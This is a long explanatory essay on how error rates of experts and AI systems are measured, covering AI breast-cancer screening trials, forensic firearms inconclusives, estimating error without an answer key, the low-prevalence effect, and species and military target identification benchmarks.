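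Leaving these scans unread would therefore have missed eight cancers and avoided about 1,270 false alarms, about 160 for each missed cancer. At Dennison's ratio of ten to one, a clinic should let the software clear them. The median participant in the study by Boone and colleagues would accept 2,250 false alarms to find one more cancer, and so would want a radiologist to read the scans.

Ambinder mainly asked whether the software helped radiologists who work alone. The study compared their results using it with their own earlier results without it, which came from 21,630 women in 2022 and 2023. Detection rose from 6.7 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women and recalls rose from 12.3% to 12.8%, but neither change was statistically significant.

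That result is weaker evidence against the software than it seems. By a rough calculation, the true change in detection could be anywhere from 1.2 fewer to 1.8 more cancers per 1,000, a range that includes the gain of 1.4 in MASAI. Staff and patients may also have changed between the two periods. But a smaller benefit is plausible, because the American radiologists were already recalling 12% of women, compared with about 3% in Stockholm, and readers who flag that many scans may leave fewer visible cancers for software to find.

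### How anyone learns who had cancer

Most women in these studies never have a test that could prove they are healthy. If radiologists recall a woman and still suspect cancer after further imaging, a biopsy shows whether she has it. If they do not recall her, researchers must wait to see whether she develops symptoms or has cancer at a later screen. In ScreenTrustCAD, 55,167 of the 55,581 women had no biopsy.

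Checking only the flagged cases causes verification bias. A cancer that every reader misses does not appear in the data, so all the readers look more sensitive than they are. Dembrower and colleagues therefore did not report sensitivity for any reader. They could still compare how many cancers each combination of readers found, because a flag from any reader led to the same checks. But if the radiologists wrongly dismissed a cancer that only the AI had flagged, the case counted as a false alarm by the AI. The researchers planned to follow the women for 23 months to look for such cases.

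Following women after screening helps to identify missed cancers, but the length of follow-up affects the measured sensitivity. The British study of Google's software followed women for 39 months and found that the first radiologist had a sensitivity of 43.7%. In MASAI, two radiologists reached 73.8%. Two readers should do better than one, but the British figures also imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, more than twice as many as in either MASAI group. British clinics screen women every three years, so 39 months would include many cancers found at the next screen. The researchers would have counted these as misses, though some may have been too small to see at the first screen.

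Not all interval cancers are misses. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, asked radiologists to look again at the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 and nothing abnormal in the other 82.

This means MASAI's 20% margin could allow avoidable misses to rise by much more than 20%. If the Swiss proportion applied in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers after double reading would have been visible on the earlier scan. A 20% rise would add about 19 interval cancers. If all of these had been visible on the earlier scan, avoidable misses could rise by almost two thirds without exceeding the margin.

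MASAI's sensitivity figures have another weakness, which is that they imply about 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group, although randomisation should have made the true numbers about equal. Chance may explain part of the gap. The double-reading group may also have had similar cancers that nobody has found yet, in which case double reading's true sensitivity was below 73.8%, perhaps as low as 62%. Some of the additional 65 cancers in the AI group may never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favours the explanation that double reading missed cancers that mattered, because most of the additional ones were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would help to show whether the panel is right.

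### What American regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses radiologists as a comparator to establish whether software improves their performance, not whether it equals them. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a nonbinding guidance document, covers software that marks suspicious areas on an image for a clinician to examine. Federal rules require the manufacturer to show that such a device "improves reader performance in the intended use population".

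The usual evidence is a reader study in which the same clinicians read the same scans with and without the software. If the two readings take place in separate sessions, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between them so that the clinicians forget the images. The people who decide the reference answers should not also be readers in the study. Manufacturers may include a higher share of cancers and difficult cases than a clinic would see, although the FDA warns that this can bias the results.

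Software could therefore match the average radiologist and still fail this test if it found only the cancers radiologists already find. Software that is worse than a radiologist could pass by catching cancers that radiologists tend to overlook. Passing is not evidence that the software can work alone, and the rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, describes these devices as "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist".

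The guidance does not cover software that both detects and diagnoses, which includes some mammography products. eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* is a separate rule for software that helps diagnose suspected cancers, and it also leaves diagnosis and treatment decisions to the clinician.

### The trial that would settle replacement

The largest trial so far will not test replacement of all human readers. England launched EDITH in November 2026, at a cost of £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each clinic day will follow one of three arrangements at random:

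- two human readers
- one human reader, with AI as the second
- AI that sorts scans to one or two human readers

The researchers will look for at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and tolerate up to two more recalls per 1,000. If the software cannot read a woman's scan, she gets standard care but still counts in her assigned group, so the results will include the kind of gap that appeared in Aberdeen. But at least one person will read every scan in all three groups.

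A trial of replacing radiologists with software would randomly assign women to double reading by radiologists or to reading by software alone. The researchers would have to decide beforehand who makes the recall decision. If radiologists still review every flagged scan, as in ScreenTrustCAD, the trial tests only whether software can safely clear scans. The researchers would also have to keep the software unchanged throughout the trial.

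Interval cancers would be the natural main outcome, but they are rare. At the Swedish rate of 1.76 per 1,000, the trial would need about 540,000 women to have an 80% chance of passing with a 20% margin if the two methods were equal. A 10% margin would require almost 2 million. British programmes could enrol fewer women because the three years between screens allow more interval cancers to appear. Researchers could also offer MRI scans to a random sample of women whom neither method flagged, which would reveal some of the missed cancers without a wait of several years.

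Two radiologists may no longer be the right comparator by the time a trial of AI reading alone ends. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI with one radiologist found 261 cancers and AI alone found 246, about 6% fewer. If clinics adopt the combination as standard practice, AI alone will have to match that instead.

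## Why expert error is hard to measure in open-world identification

Open-world identification means naming what is there when nobody can list all the possible kinds beforehand. Drivers, soldiers and naturalists have to identify whatever turns up, including things they have never seen before, whereas breast screening looks for one known disease.

An error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of things to identify. In an open world, people can dispute both numbers. Forensic scientists have argued about them for years, because American judges may consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit its results as evidence. In *‘Inconclusives’*, Biedermann considers it implausible that a single figure from one study could describe a whole forensic discipline.

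### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose an expert sorts photographs into two kinds, and evaluators mark the answers against a key. The expert is wrong with probability e and the key with probability r, independently of each other. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

e(1 − r) + r(1 − e)

If the expert is wrong on 2% of the photographs and the answer key is wrong on 5%, the two disagree on 6.8%. Scoring the expert against the key therefore makes their error rate look more than three times as high as it is, and most of the apparent mistakes are errors in the key.

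An evaluator who knows r can calculate the expert's error rate from the observed disagreement, d, using e = (d − r)/(1 − 2r), which gives 2% again. But estimating a good expert's error rate this way requires knowing r very precisely. With the same 6.8% disagreement, a key error rate of 4% would imply an expert error rate of 3.0%, and a key error rate of 6% would imply 0.9%.

The formula fails if the expert and the key make the same mistakes. Suppose the expert misidentifies 2% of photographs and the key has the same wrong answer for each. The two then disagree on only 3% of photographs, and the expert is right about every one of them, while all the expert's real mistakes are marked correct. If both made exactly the same mistakes, the observed error rate would be zero. This is a real risk when the key comes from people with the same training looking at the same pictures. Guyll, Madon and colleagues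 warn in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023) that a panel of experts can reach a firm consensus that is wrong, and that its members may give a different answer another day.

The best remedy is an answer key that doesn't depend on anyone's visual judgment. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) used bullets from recorded test firings, so they knew which gun each one came from. In *Open-Insect*, Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025) used DNA for moths photographed in Panama. They judged 59 species to be probably new to science because their DNA differed by more than 1.5% from the closest match in a reference database.

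These methods are limited because the 1.5% threshold for separating similar species is a convention and DNA testing requires a specimen. Analysts can't collect a sample from a vehicle that left after being photographed once from the air.

### Estimating error without a key

Statisticians can sometimes estimate error rates from the pattern of agreement among several observers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed the best-known method in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers.

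A simple version shows how it works. Three experts, A, B and C, sort the same photographs into two kinds, and each is equally likely to mistake either kind for the other. Define an expert's skill as s = 1 − 2e, so that a perfect expert scores 1 and a coin-tosser scores 0. If errors are independent, the disagreement between A and B satisfies 1 − 2d = s(A) × s(B). The same holds for the other two pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns:

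s(A) = √[(1 − 2d(AB)) × (1 − 2d(AC)) ÷ (1 − 2d(BC))]

Suppose A and B disagree on 6.8% of photographs, A and C on 11.6%, and B and C on 14%. The formula uses only these rates, not the correct answers, and gives A a skill of 0.96, which means an error rate of 2%. It gives error rates of 5% for B and 10% for C.

The full model gives each observer a confusion matrix, a table that lists the probability of each possible answer for each true kind. A computer estimates the true kinds from the answers, uses them to estimate the tables, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model requires each observer to behave consistently. The model also requires observers' errors to be independent of one another once the true kind is fixed.

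Shared mistakes violate the second condition. Suppose all three experts misidentify another 3% of photographs because the subject looks exactly like the other kind. A's true error rate is now 4.9%, but the formula gives 1.9%. The experts agree slightly more often than before, so their estimated error rates fall even though they make more mistakes.

Specialists cause a different problem. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyses a case in which some workers are experts on one type of item and know nothing about another. The Dawid–Skene model then does worse than a majority vote, because a single table of error rates cannot describe someone who is excellent on moths but guesses at beetles. Naturalists and soldiers often specialise this way.

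The tables also require a list of kinds. With 1,000 kinds, each observer's table contains 999,000 probabilities to estimate, and it has no row for a kind that nobody has named.

In 1980 Hui and Walter published a method for estimating error rates with only two observers, provided that both examine the same two groups and the target is more common in one group than in the other. The six unknowns are each observer's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence in each group. Each group supplies three independent figures (how often both observers say yes, how often only the first does, and how often only the second does), which gives six equations. The method assumes that the observers' errors are independent and that each observer is equally accurate in both groups. People probably violate the second assumption, because they miss more targets when targets are rare.

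### How to count "unsure"

Suppose an expert examines 100 objects, identifies 70 correctly and 5 wrongly, and answers "unsure" for the other 25. The error rate is 5% if the "unsure" answers count toward the total but not as errors, 6.7% (5 of 75) if they are excluded, and 30% if they count as errors.

In forensic firearms work, the choice of rule matters far more than this. Examiners compare marks on bullets to decide whether the same gun fired them. They can declare an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. Monson and colleagues tested 173 American examiners, who gave these answers for bullets:

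| | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,076 | 20 |
| Inconclusive | 288 | 1,861 |
| Elimination | 41 | 961 |
| Error rate, treating inconclusives as harmless | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Error rate, leaving inconclusives out | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Error rate, treating inconclusives as errors | 23% | 66% |

Firearms examiners wrongly link a bullet to a gun less than 1% of the time, but they fail to recognise that bullets came from different guns two thirds of the time. Defenders and critics of the profession can therefore each cite a true figure that supports their view.

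Monson and colleagues used the most lenient of the three rules. Albright and Scurich (2024), in *A call for open science in forensics*, object that low error rates of this kind show only that examiners do well on the comparisons they choose to judge. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, make a similar point with an imaginary method that never makes an error but is useless, because it always returns "inconclusive".

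Biedermann doesn't think an abstention can be an error, because the examiner has claimed nothing that could be false. Anyone who calls it an error must first decide what the examiner should have said. This view seems right for a single answer, but it is less helpful to a court or regulator, which also needs to know how often the expert gives a useful answer.

In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) try to separate how much examiners and test items each contribute to inconclusive answers. They imagine two studies, each with eight examiners, four items and 25% inconclusive answers. In one, two examiners answer "inconclusive" on every item and the rest never do, so the inconclusives come from the examiners. In the other, all eight examiners answer "inconclusive" on the same item and on no others, so the inconclusives come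 from the item. Real studies fall in between, and Luby and Kadane estimate the examiners' share by comparing how much the rate of inconclusives varies between examiners with how much it varies between items.

Their model attributes to the examiners 87% of the inconclusives on bullets from different guns, and 20% of those in a study of fingerprints from different fingers. If these inconclusives count as failures, the failure rate is 51% for the bullets and 4% for the fingerprints. The bullet figures include only examiners who made at least some eliminations from fine marks. Some of the excluded examiners may work in laboratories that forbid such eliminations unless the examiner has the gun itself.

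These figures don't show that examiners made errors in half of those bullet comparisons. Some examiners may abstain more often because they were trained to be cautious, not because they see less. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* reports that rates of inconclusive answers differ starkly between regions with different training and reporting norms. The method can also underestimate error. If every examiner lacks the skill to resolve a comparison, they will all abstain, and the model will attribute the abstentions to the item.

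Swofford and colleagues would publish the whole table of answers instead of choosing a rule. This is the safest option, partly because inconclusive answers can be evidence. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, examiners were inconclusive on about 6% of cartridge cases from the same gun and 36% of those from different guns. An inconclusive answer was therefore evidence in the suspect's favour, since it was more than five times as likely when the guns were different.

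A regulator who needs a single error rate can count the final result of each abstention. Suppose an expert abstains on 25 of 100 objects, and a closer look identifies 20 of those correctly and 5 wrongly. With the 5 errors among the other 75, the whole procedure makes 10 errors per 100 objects, however abstentions on the first look are scored. A naturalist usually has time for a closer look, but a driver at 60 mph doesn't, so the regulator would have to count what the car did, such as braking for a plastic bag.

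### Objects that nobody noticed

An evaluator can't count a miss without knowing that something was there, and nobody has a complete list of what is in a forest or on a road. Ecologists often deal with this by comparing what two observers find when they search the same place separately.

Suppose the first observer finds 80 objects and the second finds 70, with 56 on both lists. The second observer found 56 of the first observer's 80, or 70%. If the second observer also found 70% of everything present, there were about 100 objects:

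80 × 70 ÷ 56 = 100

The first observer's sensitivity is then 80%. The two lists contain 94 different objects, so about six escaped both people.

Estimating the total number of objects from the overlap between two observers' lists works only if the objects one observer finds are no more likely than the others to be found by the second. Suppose there are 200 objects. Half are easy, and each observer finds 90% of them. The rest are camouflaged, and each observer finds 30%. Each observer then reports 120 objects, with 90 in common, which gives an estimated total of 160 (120 × 120 / 90). Each observer appears to find 75% of the objects but actually finds 60%. Any objects that neither observer can see appear on neither list, so the estimate omits them.

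Other mistakes bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If each observer in the first example also reported ten things that weren't there, and none of these matched, the estimated total would rise from 100 to 129, and the observers would seem to miss more than they do.

Evaluators can pair observers that work differently, such as a person and a radar, to reduce the number of objects that both miss, though some will still escape both. In the Stockholm screening study, AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed. Comparing the two radiologists only with each other could not have revealed these misses.

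### People miss more when targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that imitated airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Experience doesn't seem to protect people from this effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners.

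*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not change reliably, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

A change in people's willingness to say yes could by itself produce Wolfe's figures. Suppose someone misses 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of harmless images. If they start demanding more evidence before saying yes, and so miss 30% of targets, the standard model of detection predicts that their false alarm rate will fall to about 0.8%. When 1% of images contain a target, this change reduces their total error rate from 7% to about 1%. People may therefore be adjusting sensibly to how common targets are if all errors matter equally, but in airport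 security they do not.

The rise from 7% to 30% can't be used as a correction factor for every job. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right, which rarely happens at work. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, so unimpressive results may have gone unpublished. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images. The figure is 0.3% to 0.4% in North American breast screening, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, and a truly strange object on a road must be even rarer.

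The usual way to measure misses under working conditions is to plant test items. Airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, and the supervisor then checks whether the screener stops the bag. There is normally no complete list of what the screener should have found, but the supervisor knows which items were planted. Some forensic laboratories plant mock cases for the same purpose.

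Planted test items have to pass as real. Undark (2026) reports that firearms examiners in Houston who recognised test cases gave more inconclusive answers. Researchers may not be free to hide a test, however. Monson and colleagues had to obtain the examiners' informed consent, so all the examiners knew they were taking part in a study.

Planting weapons to measure screeners' miss rate also changes that rate. Estimating a miss rate of 10% to within three percentage points takes about 400 planted weapons, or 400,000 bags if a supervisor plants one in every 1,000. Planting one in every 50 would cut the number of bags to 20,000, but weapons would then appear in at least 2% of images, and screeners would probably miss fewer of them than they would without the test. An airport could avoid this mismatch by permanently planting weapons at the same rate, so that screeners always work under test conditions.

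The evidence is mixed on whether constantly planting targets also reduces misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did no better than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms.

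### Kinds that were not on the list

A supervisor who plants test items can plant only kinds of things that someone has already thought of. Any test built from a list of known kinds has the same limit. The right answer is never "none of these", so an observer who always gives the nearest familiar name could score 100% and still misidentify every new kind.

If a share u of the objects in service are of unlisted kinds, the overall error rate is

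(1 − u) × error on listed kinds + u × error on unlisted kinds

An expert's total error rate depends on the error rate on listed kinds, the share of objects that are unlisted, and the error rate on those unlisted objects. A test on listed kinds measures only the first. If experts make errors on 2% of objects of listed kinds, and 5% of all objects are unlisted, the total error rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 6.9%, depending on how often they misidentify the unlisted ones.

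Chen and colleagues measured how weakly software's ability to name known species is related to its ability to flag unknown ones. They trained classifiers on 2,497 moth species from north-eastern North America, and the classifiers correctly named about 90% of new photographs of those species. They then tried more than 20 ways of using the same classifiers to flag moths not on the list, and scored each by the area under its ROC curve, on which guessing would score 50%.

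For unlisted moths from the same region, the scores ranged from 40% to 87%. A classifier's 90% accuracy on listed species was therefore almost no guide to whether it would detect an unlisted one. Moths from Australia were easier to detect, with a best score of 94%, because they looked less like the listed species. Something new is hardest to recognise as new when it resembles something familiar. For a soldier, an example could be a civilian vehicle with pipes on its roof.

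Researchers can run this experiment on software because they can keep a species out of its training. This is already harder with large models that someone else has trained. When Chen and colleagues tested one, they had to remove every unlisted species it had seen before from the test. No one has a record of every species a person has seen. A botanist may have seen a species in their grandmother's garden even if it is missing from their official checklist. Researchers could show people invented objects instead, but they could not know whether these are as hard to recognise as the real novelties of the next ten years.

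The share of unlisted objects, u, is easier to estimate. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out that the chance that the next item is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of items seen. If a survey records 1,000 objects on a road and 30 kinds appear only once, about 3% of the next objects will be of kinds it has not recorded. The estimate assumes that the future resembles the survey, so it would not account for a sudden arrival like the delivery robot in the earlier example.

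The number of new kinds an expert finds depends on what counts as a kind. A surveyor who records only "van" will find fewer than one who records every make and body type. The expert's error rate also depends on the level of detail, so there is no single rate to measure until someone sets that level. For example, someone who calls an unfamiliar wolf spider a spider is right at one level of detail but has no answer at the next.

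### What photographs leave out

Most comparisons between people and software use stored images, because both can then examine the same thing. But a picture usually contains too little information to identify the species with certainty (Goeau, Bonnet and Joly, 2025, *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018*), and even the best experts sometimes disagree about one. In the field, a botanist can turn a leaf over, smell it, notice the soil and come back when the plant is in flower. A soldier can watch what a vehicle does for ten minutes. An expert who fails on a photograph may have failed only because the photograph lacked the necessary evidence.

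Removing context probably hurts people more than software. When Chen and colleagues hid the background in a set of moth photographs, their classifier's accuracy fell from 71% to 64%, and part of that fall may have come from accidentally covering legs and antennae. The classifier had relied little on the background. A test on cropped photographs could therefore show a classifier matching an expert who would easily outperform it outdoors.

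Monson and colleagues' study was a fair test of individual examiners, but not of a procedure that includes review by a colleague. The researchers asked examiners not to discuss their conclusions or use their laboratory's quality checks. In the laboratory that *Blind testing in firearms* describes, a second examiner reviews an inconclusive decision and can dispute it.

Field tests restore the missing cues but give the evaluator less control. Each object appears only once, under one lighting condition, and the evaluator still needs an independent way to identify it.

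### When an expert rate can be stated

Because of these problems, *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024) concludes that firearms examiners' error rates remain unknown, even though the researchers in such studies can know which gun fired each bullet. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024) advise against summarising their own study with overall rates, because the results varied so much with the gun and the examiner. In the study by Monson and colleagues, an average would describe neither the 139 of 173 examiners who made no errors on bullets nor the one who wrongly matched 4 of 18 pairs from different guns.

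A narrower claim can avoid most of the objections. For example, a railway that wants to know how often its drivers overlook obstacles needs them only to react to anything large enough to cause harm, not to name it. This replaces an open-ended question with a yes-or-no question, although it remains impossible to list every obstacle. The railway could then report a result such as "On ordinary daytime shifts on this line, drivers failed to react in time to 4 of 100 objects that we placed beside the track without warning."

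That rate has a clear meaning. The railway placed the objects, so it knows what was there without relying on another driver's eyesight. A driver who is unsure counts as a failure only if they don't brake. The drivers have their usual view and knowledge of the route, and if the objects are rare enough, they also have their usual expectation that nothing will happen. The railway would also have to publish the number of false alarms.

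With 4 misses in 100, the true miss rate for objects like these could be from about 1% to 10%. To learn about unfamiliar kinds, the railway could let outsiders choose half of the objects and then report the results for that half separately. If drivers missed far more of the outsiders' objects, the overall 4% would be a poor predictor of how they would do on the next unexpected object. If they missed about the same number, the railway could reasonably expect similar performance on other unusual objects of that size and contrast, but it would still have no rate for objects unlike any the outsiders chose.

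## What tests of experts have found: species and military targets

Naturalists and military analysts both have to identify things without a complete list of possible answers. When researchers and armies have tested them, some of their scores have been surprisingly low, partly because the tests gave them much less information than they have at work.

### Bumblebees, plankton and plants

In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2016) showed 20 pairs of bumblebee pictures to 40 non-experts and to seven experts recruited through a bumblebee conservation organisation. For each pair, participants said whether the two bees belonged to the same species, or answered "don't know". They had no time limit and went through the set three times.

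On average, the experts could name about 21 British bumblebee species from memory, while the non-experts could name less than one. Yet the experts judged only 56% of the pairs correctly, and the two groups of non-experts scored between 54% and 57%. Guessing between "same" and "different" would give 50%.

The experts answered "don't know" on 11% of pairs and were wrong on 33%. The non-experts with a background in conservation rarely answered "don't know" and were wrong on 42%. Excluding "don't know" answers, the experts were right on 63% of pairs and these non-experts on about 57%. With only seven experts, that gap could be due to chance.

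The experts were also more likely to give the same answer in all three rounds, but not reliably more likely to give the same *correct* answer. An employer who judged them by their consistency would therefore overrate them.

The pictures came from two field guides, and the two in a matching pair were by different artists. People had to decide whether two artists had painted the same species, which is an unusual task for someone who knows the living insect. Austen and colleagues point out that experts can normally use a bee's behaviour, flight season or a specimen, and can consult identification keys. The 56% is therefore better evidence about field-guide pictures than about how often these experts would be wrong in the field.

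An average score also depends on which species the evaluator picks. Austen and colleagues cite an earlier test in which experts correctly identified 72% of dinoflagellates, a kind of microscopic plankton. Their accuracy ranged from 38% for one species to 95% for another, so an evaluator could substantially lower or raise the same experts' average by changing the mix of species. Experts who had learned in the field also did better than those who had learned mainly from books.

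Goeau and colleagues described a 2018 contest in which nine specialists in French plants and 19 automated systems identified plants from photographs. The best systems did almost as well as the best botanists. The organisers attributed many of the experts' difficulties to information missing from the photographs. Software has improved a great deal since, so the contest no longer shows how machines compare with botanists.

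Most research on identifying bumblebees from photographs does not test experts. *Quantifying effectiveness and best practices for bumblebee identification from photographs* notes that researchers usually mark amateurs' answers against an expert's, which assumes the expert is right. Experts may also underestimate the difficulty. In *Using Bumble Bee Watch to investigate the accuracy and perception*, experts generally rated species as easier to identify than the website's ordinary users did. Misidentification can do harm even in conservation work, as when New Zealand hunters culling pukeko, a common bird, shot threatened takahē by mistake.

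### Snakes and the 99% ideal

Snakes bite about 5 million people a year, and in nearly half of cases nobody identifies the snake, according to Durso, Moorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Learning Computer Vision Benchmark for Snake Species Identification From Photographs*. Many doctors wait for symptoms and treat those. If they knew the species, they could sometimes choose a more suitable antivenom, or send patients bitten by harmless snakes home sooner.

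Durso and colleagues proposed that an ideal tool would name the species correctly more than 99% of the time from a single poor photograph. This target was their opinion and was not derived from what people can do. They recruited 250 experts through Facebook groups and the wildlife-recording website iNaturalist. These experts identified the species correctly 43% of the time, the genus 56% of the time and the family 75% of the time. For privacy reasons, the researchers collected no information about the experts, so some may have been keen amateurs and others professional herpetologists.

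The researchers also ran a contest to build software to recognise 45 snake species, nearly all of them North American. They tested the winner on 248 photographs, many chosen because the snake was blurred, distant or half hidden by plants. Volunteers from online snake groups labelled the same photographs.

| How the researchers scored the answers | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Across all 45 species the software had learned | 68% | 73% |
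| Across only the 27 species in the photographs | 79% | 72% |

The software scores higher on the first line, and the people score higher on the second. People could choose from more than 3,700 species of snake, while the software could choose from only 45, and there is no obviously fair way to correct for that difference. The software dates from 2019, so its scores are out of date, but anyone who compares a person with a newer system still has to choose how to correct for such a difference.

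People and software can also make different mistakes even when their totals are similar. The software mistook 17% of the copperheads, which are venomous, for a harmless garter snake, and 14% of the cottonmouths, also venomous, for a harmless hognose snake. People almost never made the first mistake and made the second at most 3% of the time. No species had more than ten pictures, so 17% is probably one photograph out of six. But a doctor would care far more about that one photograph than about the many cases in which the software confused two harmless snakes. The garter snake doesn't live where copperheads do, so the software might have avoided the error if it had been given the photograph's location.

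A more basic problem with the 99% ideal is that even a perfect system might not reach it, because some test photographs may have the wrong name. Durso and colleagues checked 336 of the iNaturalist photographs they used for training and found that five, or 1.5%, had the wrong name. If the test photographs from the same website had the same share of wrong names, a perfect system would score about 98.5%.

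Experts may not agree on the right names for some snakes. Biologists divide North American ratsnakes into three proposed species largely by DNA, but the people who labelled the photographs had only the picture and the location. In one test, the software labelled 31% of the photographs of one proposed species as another. All three are harmless, so confusing them would not harm a bitten patient.

A limit on how often the tool calls a venomous snake harmless would suit doctors better than a single error rate for all species, and it would be practical to check. If the tool made no such mistake on 300 photographs of venomous snakes, then by the rule of three used earlier for road deaths, the rate is probably below 1%, at least for similar snakes and photographs. Someone who had examined the snake itself would need to identify the species in each photograph.

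Herpetologists may also be the wrong people to compare this software with. In the United States, only 45% of snakebite records from 2013 to 2015 included the species. The software correctly identified 84% of 42,688 more ordinary photographs. Where no expert is available, a tool that accurate could still be useful for suggesting what to look for, but it would be dangerous for a doctor to send a patient home because of its answer.

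### Insects that are not on the list

The snake software could only output one of 45 names, so it would have misnamed any other kind of snake. Chen and colleagues' Open-Insect tests measure how well software can avoid that mistake by flagging moths from species it was not trained on.

Undiscovered moths are hard to collect in large numbers, so the researchers mostly used known species from neighbouring areas as stand-ins. Of the 617 stand-ins for north-eastern North America, 75% belonged to the same genus as a moth the software had learned. For the Australian moths it was 12%, which helps to explain why software could flag them more easily.

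Software did better when it was also trained on similar species outside its list. The researchers trained some systems on thousands of these extra moth species, and the best scored 92% on unlisted Central American moths, where guessing would score 50%. For another of these systems, replacing the extra moths with photographs of everyday objects lowered the score by about five points. *CUBE* (2026) describes a newer method that also learns from extra species, and reports the best result so far on the Central American moths.

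Software that scores 92% can still raise many more false alarms than real finds. Suppose the scores it gives moths follow the usual bell curves, and biologists set the threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of familiar moths. It would then flag about 63% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of the next 10,000 moths are unfamiliar, it flags 63 of them along with 495 familiar ones. A taxonomist then has to look through nearly nine moths for each unfamiliar one, which is still much less work than looking through all 10,000.

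Chen and colleagues did not test people on this task. The correct answers came from specialists and DNA. A fair comparison between people and the software would be hard because the software used images only 126 pixels across, and a taxonomist would want the specimen.

*TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar problem to 12 general-purpose AI models. The test used 200 photographs of 100 well-documented insect species and 237 photographs of 100 rare ones, the latter mostly from light traps in Central and South America. The models had to give each insect's order, family, genus and species, and to answer "Unknown" wherever they were unsure. They earned credit for naming a species when the insect was well documented and for answering "Unknown" when it was rare.

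| Model | Score on familiar insects | Score on unfamiliar insects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47% | 68% |
| o3 | 32% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 88% |

Claude 3 Opus tied with two other models for the top score on unfamiliar insects, 87.76% (208 of 237 photographs), but it never named a species for a familiar insect either. Any model would probably get the same score by always answering "Unknown", because twelve of the rare species did have a species label and the other 29 photographs were probably of those. This is a real example of the kind of useless method that Swofford and colleagues imagined.

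The score on familiar insects has the opposite flaw, because models got credit for naming any species, right or wrong. GPT-4.1 scored highest on this measure but named no species correctly, although it placed every familiar insect in the correct taxonomic order. None of the 12 models scored above 3% for naming species correctly. Newer models may do much better than these, which all date from 2025 or earlier, but this scoring would still give credit for a confident wrong name.

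In this test, "novel" means that the models had probably never seen the insect. Chiranjeevi and colleagues say that other entomologists might well recognise many of these insects. The entomologists on the project labelled the photographs and reviewed the models' explanations, so the test does not provide an expert error rate for a model to match. Such a rate would be hard to establish, because a hurried expert might accept an answer that they would doubt after a closer look. In one review, an expert at first found a model's identification of a moth as *Rivula propinqualis* plausible, then looked more closely at the spots on its wings and judged it unlikely.

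Two researchers quoted in University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think* argue that good results in one place rarely carry over to another, and that software may not alert the user to something new. The TerraIncognita results partly support them. Many of the models often answered "Unknown", but they did so for familiar insects too, so that answer was only weak evidence that an insect was unusual.

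### Maven and the 84% figure

In 2024 Bloomberg reported a direct comparison between people and Maven, the American military's targeting software. Analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were right 84% of the time and Maven about 60%.

Second-hand accounts differ on what the test involved. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, the analysts and the software were identifying objects. An article on Nordot, a news site, says they were identifying a tank and that Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow. Recognising one kind of vehicle is a much narrower task than identifying objects of any kind. The summary omits the number of images, the false-alarm rate, how the right answers were established, and whether the analysts and the software saw the same pictures.

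Two accounts of Maven's early days show why the missing false-alarm rate matters. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that the first version recognised people, vehicles and buildings in drone video with about 80% accuracy after a week of combat trials. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong.

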